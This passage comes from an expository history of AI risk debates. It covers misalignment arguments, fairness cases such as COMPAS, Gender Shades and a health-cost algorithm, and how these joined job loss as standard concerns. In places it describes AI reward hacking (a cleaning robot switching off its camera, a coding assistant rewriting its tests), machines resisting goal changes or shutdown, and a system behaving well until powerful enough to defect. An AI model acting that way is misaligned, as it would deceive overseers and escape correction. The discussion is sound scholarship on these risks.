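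Hanson's objection weakens the premise without refuting it. Slow progress would give people time to find and correct faults in weaker systems, and rival systems might restrain each other. But slow progress would not stop machines from eventually becoming much more capable than people.

### Why exact values are hard to state

Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* describes machines built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". The instruction sounds humane but leaves out freedom, and the machines follow it so strictly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize people who resist.

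Yudkowsky thought that any short list of values would have gaps like this. In an essay collected on the website Read the Sequences, he considered a future shaped by nearly all human values, but not the dislike of boredom. Such a future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. He also listed replies he had often heard, such as that a superintelligent machine would surely notice its goal was mistaken and rewrite it. But the machine would judge any rewrite by the goal it already had. Omohundro gave the example of a system that loves books, which would consider it a disaster to let someone change its goal to burning them.

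The American computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised a more practical objection. In 2001 he had proposed building machines to recognize human happiness and value it. Yudkowsky countered that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligent machine would recognize happiness better than any person and would not mistake a picture for it. Yudkowsky (2006) replied on several mailing lists, arguing mainly that a machine could know what its designers meant and still pursue what they had specified.

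Hibbard was right that a capable machine would understand people, which suggests that having it learn their values would work better than writing out a list. Yudkowsky proposed something similar. He wanted AI to act on what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", where those wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues point out that he left important details open, including how much agreement would be enough. Learning doesn't remove the original difficulty, because designers still have to specify what counts as having learned the right thing.

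### How a better machine can do worse

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production months earlier, the factory has filled his warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, and he goes bankrupt. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each bottle costs 40 cents to make and sells for $1, customers buy at most 1,000 a day, and unsold bottles are worthless. The software's goal is to make as many bottles as possible.

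| Software | Bottles made per day | Bottles sold | Owner's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 800 | $480 |
| Weak | 1,000 | 1,000 | $600 |
| Better | 2,000 | 1,000 | $200 |
| Best | 4,000 | 1,000 | −$600 |

The software improves by its own measure in every row. At first the owner benefits too, which gives him a reason to trust it and pay for an upgrade. Above 1,000 bottles, however, making more no longer means earning more, so each improvement costs him money, and the version that does what he asked for best loses $600 a day.

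Greater ability also gives the software more ways to go wrong. Suppose a daily furnace inspection reduces output by 100 bottles. A weak program that controls only the speed of the conveyor belt can't cancel the inspections. A stronger one that can change the factory's schedule cancels them all, because its goal counts bottles and ignores the risk of fire. An even stronger one might take the town's water. A system that maximizes one quantity will sacrifice anything that quantity leaves out, however valuable, for even a tiny gain.

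Some omissions do no harm. The owner could safely ignore demand if customers would buy any number of bottles. He could also protect himself by checking the warehouse every evening and turning the machine off, though this would be less reliable if the machine had reasons to avoid being switched off. Wiener's owner fails because the machine acts faster than he learns what it is doing.

### Does the conclusion follow?

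Even someone who accepts the premises can doubt that they lead to disaster. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) pointed out that Bostrom's paper needed another, unstated thesis, roughly that some of the intermediate goals shared by most systems are dangerous to people. Caplan accepted that most goals would give a machine reasons to gain power, but he called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since people aren't automatically nice either. He thought the argument needed the stronger claim that AI systems have a real chance of being dangerously hostile, which he found plausible only because governments would build hostile machines on purpose.

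Caplan had recast misalignment as misuse, but Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had already explained why it saw the problem differently. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), MIRI wrote that it worried less about bad people building AI than about the fact that no one knew how to build a self-modifying system with "known, stable preferences". Good intentions don't help a designer who can't carry them out, and the factory owner hadn't meant to harm himself. The argument shows how a serious accident could happen, but not how likely one is, because it doesn't establish how often designers would make the necessary mistakes and fail to catch them.

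### From mailing lists to bestsellers

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, originally to build advanced AI. It gradually turned to studying the dangers instead, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. People on mailing lists and on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky started, developed the arguments and settled on common terms.

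Outsiders were often dismissive. A writer on Scientific American's blog network introduced an interview with Yudkowsky by listing him among "smart people who believe things I find preposterous". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. The field was still tiny in 2013. A participant in a published conversation about MIRI's strategy said that MIRI had to start making technical progress "since no one else will" (Open Philanthropy, 2013).

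Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience in 2014. It combined the ideas above with many others, such as the risk that a machine might behave well only until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. Brundage (2015), in a review for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. None of the three was an AI researcher, so their support was stronger evidence that the idea had become respectable than that it was true.

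From 2012, neural networks, which learn from examples, improved quickly at recognizing images and then at playing video games, so powerful AI seemed less remote. An open letter in 2015 and the grants that followed drew more academics into the field. But researchers who trained neural networks still had few misalignment problems to work on, because the argument was about ideal agents, which were not much like the systems in their laboratories.

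### Misalignment as a machine-learning problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers, most of them at Google or OpenAI, gave them something to work on. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Instead of a superintelligence, its main example is a cleaning robot, which illustrates five problems:

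- Negative side effects are damage to things that the goal does not mention. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the job. A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess might simply switch off its camera.
- Scalable oversight is the problem of guiding a system when people can't check everything it does. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a lost phone, without asking its owner about every object.
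- Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without disastrous errors. The robot can experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in training and in use. Cleaning methods that the robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase and switched-off camera examples have the same flaw as the bottle factory on a smaller scale: the goal leaves something out or measures the wrong thing. Researchers could study these smaller cases in simulations and compare solutions, which they couldn't do with a paperclip machine. The same problems also appear in useful products, such as the coding assistant that rewrites its tests.

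The paper did not assume superintelligence, the most disputed premise, because a robot can break a vase without being smarter than its owner. Researchers who considered superintelligence remote, or had no opinion about it, could therefore work on misalignment. The older question about superintelligence remained open, because a method that makes a cleaning robot behave as intended might fail with a system that understands the method and can plan around it.

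## Unfair decisions by deployed systems, 1988 to 2020

People who worried about fairness began with software already in use, so they had real decisions to examine, whereas writers on misalignment were arguing about machines that nobody had built. From 2016, people concerned with fairness also had to deal with the discovery that sensible definitions of fairness can contradict each other.

### A medical school's admissions program

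In December 1986 Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, two senior lecturers at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, reported their employer to the Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body. They had recently published an article accusing other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection, and had then found that a computer program at St George's was discriminating in the same way. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) writes that Dr Franglen, the colleague who had written the program, replied "It used to be worse" when Collier confronted him.

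Franglen had wanted to save work and make the choice of applicants for interview more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how he studied staff's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview for this reason.

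The Commission published its findings in February 1988. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and changed its procedures, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), and it offered places to three people it had turned down.

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program only reproduced existing bias. Franglen's check could not have revealed this bias because it measured the program's agreement with the staff. A program that copied all their prejudices would have scored perfectly. Amazon's hiring tool had a similar flaw decades later.

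St George's had a better record than most of its rivals. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, where nobody had uncovered a biased program. Lowry and Macpherson found this comparison more worrying than reassuring. Anyone with access to a program can read its rules, which is harder to do with a selection panel, but few people at St George's had looked. The Commission criticized both the staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew but did not report it. It also recommended that the national application form include a question about race, because otherwise nobody could compare the success rates of different groups.

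### Three sources of bias

In 1996 the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a more general account of bias. According to AcaWiki's *Bias in Computer Systems*, they examined 17 computer systems from different fields and used "bias" only for those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favor of others. This definition excludes random faults and consistent differences that are not unfair to anyone.

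The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes the three sources they identified:

- Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices. The St George's program is an example, because it copied the habits of the staff.
- Technical bias comes from technical constraints. If a recruiter's screen has room for only ten names and lists them alphabetically, people called Adams have an advantage.
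- Emergent bias appears when people use a system. A telephone menu that works well for callers in one city may fail when the company expands to a region with a different accent.

Testing before release can find preexisting and technical bias but will often miss emergent bias, because the circumstances that produce it may not exist yet.

### What ProPublica measured

Unfair software became a public issue through COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, calculated it from more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and defendants who scored 5 or more were more likely to stay in jail until trial.

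In May 2016 the investigative news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the COMPAS software "biased against blacks". According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to obtain scores from 2013 and 2014 for people in Broward County, Florida. They kept only those given before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations.

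The reporters had at least two years of records for 7,214 people. They treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labeled medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
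| **Higher scores among those who did not reoffend** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **Low scores among those who reoffended** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **Reoffenders among those with higher scores** | **63%** | **59%** |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. Differences in age, sex and criminal record explained only part of this. After adjusting for them and for later offenses, ProPublica found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

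The score was not very accurate for anyone. In random pairs of defendants where only one reoffended, the reoffender had the higher risk category about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, checked this with ProPublica's data and found it roughly true at every score. Among defendants with a score of 7, for example, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. Wisconsin's Supreme Court mentioned the controversy in July 2016 but let judges keep using COMPAS in sentencing, and the US Supreme Court declined to review that decision in June 2017, according to Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*.

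### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same numbers by different totals. Among Black defendants, 805 had a higher score but did not reoffend. ProPublica divided that number by all 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants who had higher scores, which gives 37%. The corresponding figures for white defendants are 23% and 41%, so Black defendants do far worse than white defendants by ProPublica's measure and slightly better by Northpointe's.

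Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two measures are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with high scores who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who have low scores.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with high scores among those who do not reoffend.

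The formula follows from counting people. Of N people, pN reoffend, and a share 1 − FNR of those have high scores. For each of these correct high scores, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. The false positive rate is the number of incorrect high scores divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend.

Suppose the score works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). But half of one group reoffends, compared with only 30% of the other.

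| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with high scores (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All people with high scores (60% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| People with high scores who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **about 17%** |

An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to have a high score, even though nobody designed the score to treat the groups differently. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these different base rates and a nearly equal positive predictive value (the share of high-scoring defendants who reoffended), the two groups' error rates had to differ.

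The difference matters because courts use the score in their decisions. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which defendants with a high score receive the longest permitted penalty and all others receive the shortest. If the two penalties were 12 months apart, the Broward County error rates would give Black defendants who would not reoffend penalties about two and a half months longer, on average, than those of white defendants who would not reoffend.

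Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three conditions for a fair risk score. Scores must match outcomes in each group, so that about 70% of people given a 70% risk reoffend. The average score among reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate of reoffending. The proof does not depend on the scoring method, so it also applies to a judge estimating risk without a computer.

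### What the impossibility result does and does not show

When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, better programming cannot deliver every kind of equality at once. Some difference must remain, but a designer can choose where, so the result does not show that COMPAS was fair.

Chouldechova instead changed how the COMPAS scores were interpreted so that errors were equally common for both races. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, high scores were then correct for 69% of Black defendants, up from 63%, and still correct for 59% of white defendants. But the same score no longer meant the same thing for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues objected that assigning white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist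 who favored equal error rates, countered that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

Another option is to keep the PPV equal and equalize only the false positive rate. Chouldechova calculated that the score would then have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data.

Bell, Bynum and Drushchak showed in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that slightly relaxing the fairness criteria makes room for many models that satisfy several of them. Chouldechova also found that a small difference in PPV allowed a wide range of error rates. These results are compatible with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that even approximate fairness requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, because that theorem describes what happens as the permitted gaps shrink toward zero. It does not establish how much a designer can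 achieve by tolerating a gap of a few percentage points.

A court also cannot use the mathematics to decide which errors are worse, because that depends on what happens to people with high scores. Some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, so a false positive there means unnecessary help instead of unnecessary jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested changing the consequences of a high score, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. This seems the most practical proposal, because it makes false positives less harmful whichever definition of fairness a court prefers.

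The result also does not establish that the base rates were correct. ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on arrests, and many offenders are never identified. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, the records will show base rates of 40% and 25% instead of 50% for both. A score that predicts arrests accurately would then rate the first group as riskier partly because police watch it more closely.

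### Misclassified faces

COMPAS was used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, which nobody can do perfectly. Classifying photographs is easier, so large differences in error rates between groups are harder to excuse.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The usual test collections would have hidden any problem with darker skin, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. They ran the tests in April and May 2017.

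| Share of people misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| **Everyone** | **6.3%** | **10.0%** | **12.1%** |

A customer who saw only the bottom row might have thought Microsoft's product was good enough for everyone. Looking at sex and skin type separately would also have understated the problem, because most of the errors were made on darker-skinned women.

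The African photographs were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis with only the South African photographs, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The gap remained. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that set and no one else. The researchers could not identify the cause because the companies did not disclose their training data. Skin color itself might matter less than facial features or hairstyles that were rare in that data.

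The study tested software that guesses a person's sex, so it did not measure how often police face recognition identifies the wrong person. It did show that products already on sale could be very inaccurate for one group while their average accuracy looked respectable. The impossibility result does little to excuse this difference in accuracy, because it does not apply when prediction is perfect, and the products were already close to perfect for lighter-skinned men.

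### Predicting cost instead of illness

An algorithm can also be accurate and still unfair if it predicts the wrong thing. American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programs that offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had unusually good access to its input data, its scores and what later happened to the patients.

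The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

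The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Someone who can't get to a clinic costs less than someone with the same illnesses who can, so the algorithm would rate that person as healthier.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, and repeated this until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by counting chronic illnesses, which is only a rough guide to who would benefit most from extra care, but the gap was too large to be explained by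 the roughness of that measure.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a fairly simple fix, a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%.

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory made the same mistake by asking for bottles when he wanted profit. The health system wanted to find sick people, but its software selected people whose care was expensive. An AI safety researcher could reasonably call that misalignment. Obermeyer and colleagues treated it as racial bias because one group bore most of the harm.

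### How fairness became a research field

American employment law already had a numerical test for unfair hiring, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, under which no group's acceptance rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. If an employer offers jobs to 25% of the women who apply, it should offer them to at least 20% of the men. In 2016 the information scientist Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst argued that existing law could not deal with biased algorithms. Machine-learning researchers started the field of algorithmic fairness partly in response, according to *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020).

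Journalists gave researchers a case that people cared about and, just as usefully, the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to drive research on the subject. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues downloaded ProPublica's data hoping to find a score that satisfied both sides, but proved that none existed. Three other groups independently reached the same conclusion within months.

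Computer scientists turned the arguments into testable definitions of fairness. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed that similar people should get similar predictions, but it is hard to judge who is similar when prejudice has already affected people's records. In 2016 Srebro and two colleagues proposed equal error rates across groups.

Two conferences that published this work first met in February 2018. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now known as FAccT, met in New York, and its first proceedings included *Gender Shades*. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which has a broader remit, met in New Orleans. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so researchers could now build a career on fairness without presenting it as a side issue in some other field. FAccT also drew in people from outside computer science.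 Its first program included a tutorial on how pretrial detention affects defendants, which grew out of efforts by the statistician Kristian Lum to bring people with experience of the courts to academic meetings.

Kusner and Loftus recommended experiments that change one detail, such as a name, and check whether the decision changes. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test in their 2026 study of hiring by language models. The newer models in the study did not have the crudest fault of the St George's program, which marked down minority applicants because of their names.

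But Kusner and Loftus warned that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name. COMPAS would have passed a test like this because Northpointe did not use race to calculate the score, so changing a defendant's race on the form would not have changed it.

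## How the three concerns came to be listed together, 2015 to 2020

Economists who studied automation, theorists of misalignment and researchers on discrimination had mostly written for different readers. Between January 2015 and January 2017, a few conferences, official reports and a new industry body brought their concerns together. Job loss and misalignment were listed together first, and fairness joined them in 2016.

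### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders included Skype's Jaan Tallinn, invited AI researchers, economists and lawyers to San Juan for a long weekend. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the sessions. The first long session after the opening talks covered how to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting "unwanted side-effects on the labor market", and Michael Osborne was one of the speakers. The next day, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The last morning was for law and ethics, mainly who is liable when a self-driving car or a military system goes wrong. No session was about discrimination. Researchers on fairness in machine learning were still a small group and had held their first workshop only a month earlier.

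Research on job loss and misalignment was already connected at Oxford. Osborne presented his work with Carl Frey, which produced the 47% estimate. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, described that work as part of a program it shared with the Oxford Martin School.

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), after the conference. More than 70 researchers had signed it by January 11, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and over 8,000 people eventually did. The signers agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter did not mention jobs, discrimination or extinction, so engineers concerned about unreliable speech recognition and philosophers afraid of superintelligence could both sign it.

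A longer paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave the details. Its short-term priorities were, in order, unemployment and inequality, law and ethics, and technical work on making systems behave as intended. It illustrated a badly chosen goal with a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt so that it can collect it again. The long-term priorities concerned systems that surpass people at most mental tasks and might resist being switched off. Russell and colleagues argued that some research was justified even if such systems were unlikely to be built, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires.

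They mentioned race and gender once, when they warned that inequality caused by automation might fall unevenly along those lines. They covered privacy, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks, but did not discuss software that treats people unfairly.

Musk gave $10 million for research, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. The priorities paper had put jobs first, but most of the projects summarized in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* were about making AI reliable or teaching it what people want. Only two were mainly about employment: a study of tax policy in an increasingly automated economy, and a one-day meeting on the future of work, which received $69,000. Bostrom's proposed center for long-term AI policy received $1.5 million. None of the projects was about discrimination.

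This imbalance was partly deliberate. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000, explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it wanted to help build the new academic field of AI safety. The study of employment was already a large field.

### Fairness joins in 2016

Fairness reached the list mainly through government. In May 2016, the same month ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, the White House announced an initiative on the future of AI, and it helped host five public workshops. One of them, in New York, led to the first AI Now report, by the researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. They organized it around social inequality, labor, health care and ethics, and deliberately limited it to the near term, which excluded superintelligence. Crawford had recently argued in *The New York Times* that fears of superintelligent machines distracted from the discrimination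 already present in everyday software.

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice for the industry. Its themes included "safety-critical AI", "fair, transparent, and accountable AI" and "AI, labor, and the economy", and its first working groups were on these three. None of its themes was about weapons or the five companies' market power.

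The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, came out two weeks later. Its summary discussed jobs, then fairness, then safety, and ended with cybersecurity and weapons. The Council traced its concern about fairness to two government reports on "big data" from 2014. So officials were worried about unfair decisions by computers before they thought of the subject as AI.

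The Council also gave a technical reason for putting fairness and safety in one chapter: in both cases, engineers try to prevent unintended behavior and produce evidence that it is unlikely. But the Council mostly meant the safety of machines, such as cars and drones, that meet unpredictable conditions outside the laboratory. It considered human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. Misalignment therefore joined the official list in its mildest form, as ordinary engineering failure, which people could accept without believing in an intelligence explosion.

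The White House published a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December 2016. Its summary mentions algorithmic bias once, saying that a more diverse AI workforce might help reduce it, and does not mention loss of control. It puts the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two at 9% to 47%, the range of estimates from Frey and Osborne and their critics. For comparison, shrinking or closing businesses already eliminated about 6% of American jobs every three months, and other businesses created slightly more.

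Even the highest estimate looks manageable beside that figure, since losing 47% of jobs at a steady rate over ten years would mean losing about 1.2% every three months. But although a cashier whose shop closes can apply to another shop, that doesn't help if all the shops are replacing their cashiers. The Executive Office of the President accepted that much would depend on how quickly the losses came and whether they were concentrated in occupations that are hard to leave.

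In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second conference, at Asilomar in California. The program included a session on how to gain from automation without leaving people short of "income or purpose". The participants agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. The principles called for AI that shares human values, for wide sharing of its economic benefits and for serious planning against catastrophic risks. Under one, any system involved in a court's decisions should be able to explain itself to a competent human authority. None was about discrimination, although the COMPAS investigation had come out eight months earlier.

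The table shows the order in which the three concerns appear in each case. The last column includes safety in the Council's milder sense.

| | Job loss | Fairness | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico conference, 2015 | 1st | – | 2nd |
| Open letter, 2015 | – | – | 1st |
| Priorities paper, 2015 | 1st | In passing | 2nd |
| AI Now report, 2016 | 2nd | 1st | – |
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
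| White House report on AI, 2016 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| White House report on automation, 2016 (summary) | 1st | In passing | – |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 2nd | – | 1st |

Only the Partnership on AI and the White House report on AI gave each of the three concerns its own heading. The familiar list was therefore one of several, and even those two sources included other topics.

### What 84 ethics guidelines had in common

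Many companies, governments and professional bodies then began publishing ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 of these documents for *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) by searching the web and following links and references. They coded the text by hand and grouped the results under eleven principles.

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Employment was not one of the eleven principles. It came up mainly under solidarity, the rarest, which appeared in only six documents and often meant a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Catastrophic risk was not one of the eleven either, although avoiding harm covered safety and security in general.

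These counts exaggerate the gap between fairness and jobs. Jobin and her co-authors defined justice and fairness broadly enough to include access to technology and some concerns about the labor market. They also counted a document toward a principle whether it contained one sentence on the subject or a whole chapter. Still, 68 against six is a large difference, partly because most of the documents advised people who build or use AI. A developer can test a product for bias before release but can do little about national unemployment.

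By this measure, then, only one of the three concerns was near the top in 2019, and privacy was well ahead of job loss.

### Near-term and long-term risks

Many people sorted the concerns into near-term and long-term risks, as Russell and colleagues had done. Near-term risks came from systems in use or close to it, and long-term risks from much more capable systems that might never exist. Fairness was clearly a near-term concern and superintelligence clearly a long-term one. The labels also came to stand for the AI ethics and AI safety communities.

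Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh both worked on the future of AI at Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had been in Puerto Rico. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019), they called the division a mistake. They argued that research on today's systems could help with later ones, and that early decisions about regulation and cooperation would affect which systems people built later. The priorities paper supports their case, because Russell and colleagues used the same four technical headings (verification, validity, security and control) for near-term and long-term research.

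Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh put large-scale job loss among the long-term concerns, but Russell and colleagues had made it their first short-term priority. "Short-term" and "long-term" had another meaning in one of the 2015 grants. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, proposed to compare safety projects by how soon superintelligent AI might arrive, so even work on superintelligence could be short-term.

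Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) tried to clear up this confusion in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They pointed out that people used the two labels for four different things:

- whether a risk comes from current AI or from much more advanced AI
- whether its effects come soon or last into the distant future
- how certain or speculative it is
- how extreme the harm would be

Some risks are both near-term and long-term. If a government used today's face recognition to identify its opponents and stayed in power for a century as a result, the technology would be current, but the harm would be extreme and last for generations. Putting that risk in only one category ignores one of those facts. Misalignment also fits both categories, because a coding assistant that rewrites its tests is a nuisance today and has the same cause as a feared catastrophe.

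People kept using the labels despite the criticism, perhaps because the labels described the two groups of researchers better than they described the risks.

### Why these three?

One explanation is that each concern had an organized group of experts. Russell and colleagues thanked two researchers who studied automation, Osborne and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and two who had written about misalignment, Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard. Both subjects were prominent in their paper. Fairness became a regular topic as the researchers studying it organized, and by 2018 they had their own conference.

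Each concern was also easy to remember. People could repeat the 47% estimate without reading the study, and COMPAS gave fairness a real case with named defendants. The main example of misalignment, the paperclip machine, was hypothetical but vivid.

And supporters of each could propose something to do: retraining for workers, audits for biased software, and technical research for misalignment.

Autonomous weapons and privacy also had experts, memorable examples and proposed remedies. Thousands of AI researchers signed a letter against autonomous weapons in July 2015, and the proposed remedy, a ban, was simple. Privacy had specialist lawyers, famous scandals and regulators with legal powers. These advantages can explain why a concern was able to join the list, but not why misalignment, job loss and unfairness became the usual summary. Perhaps there seemed to be less need to include weapons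 and privacy in a general discussion of AI because diplomats and data-protection authorities were already dealing with them, but this is a guess and would be hard to test.

The evidence better supports a narrower point, that authors tended to put first what they could do something about. Presidential advisers led by economists wrote about jobs and training. A foundation that wanted to create a research field paid for research. Companies agreed to work on the safety and fairness of their products, but not on their own market power. None of them had compared the size of the risks, so the listing of a risk is weak evidence that it was larger than those left out.

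### What the list left out

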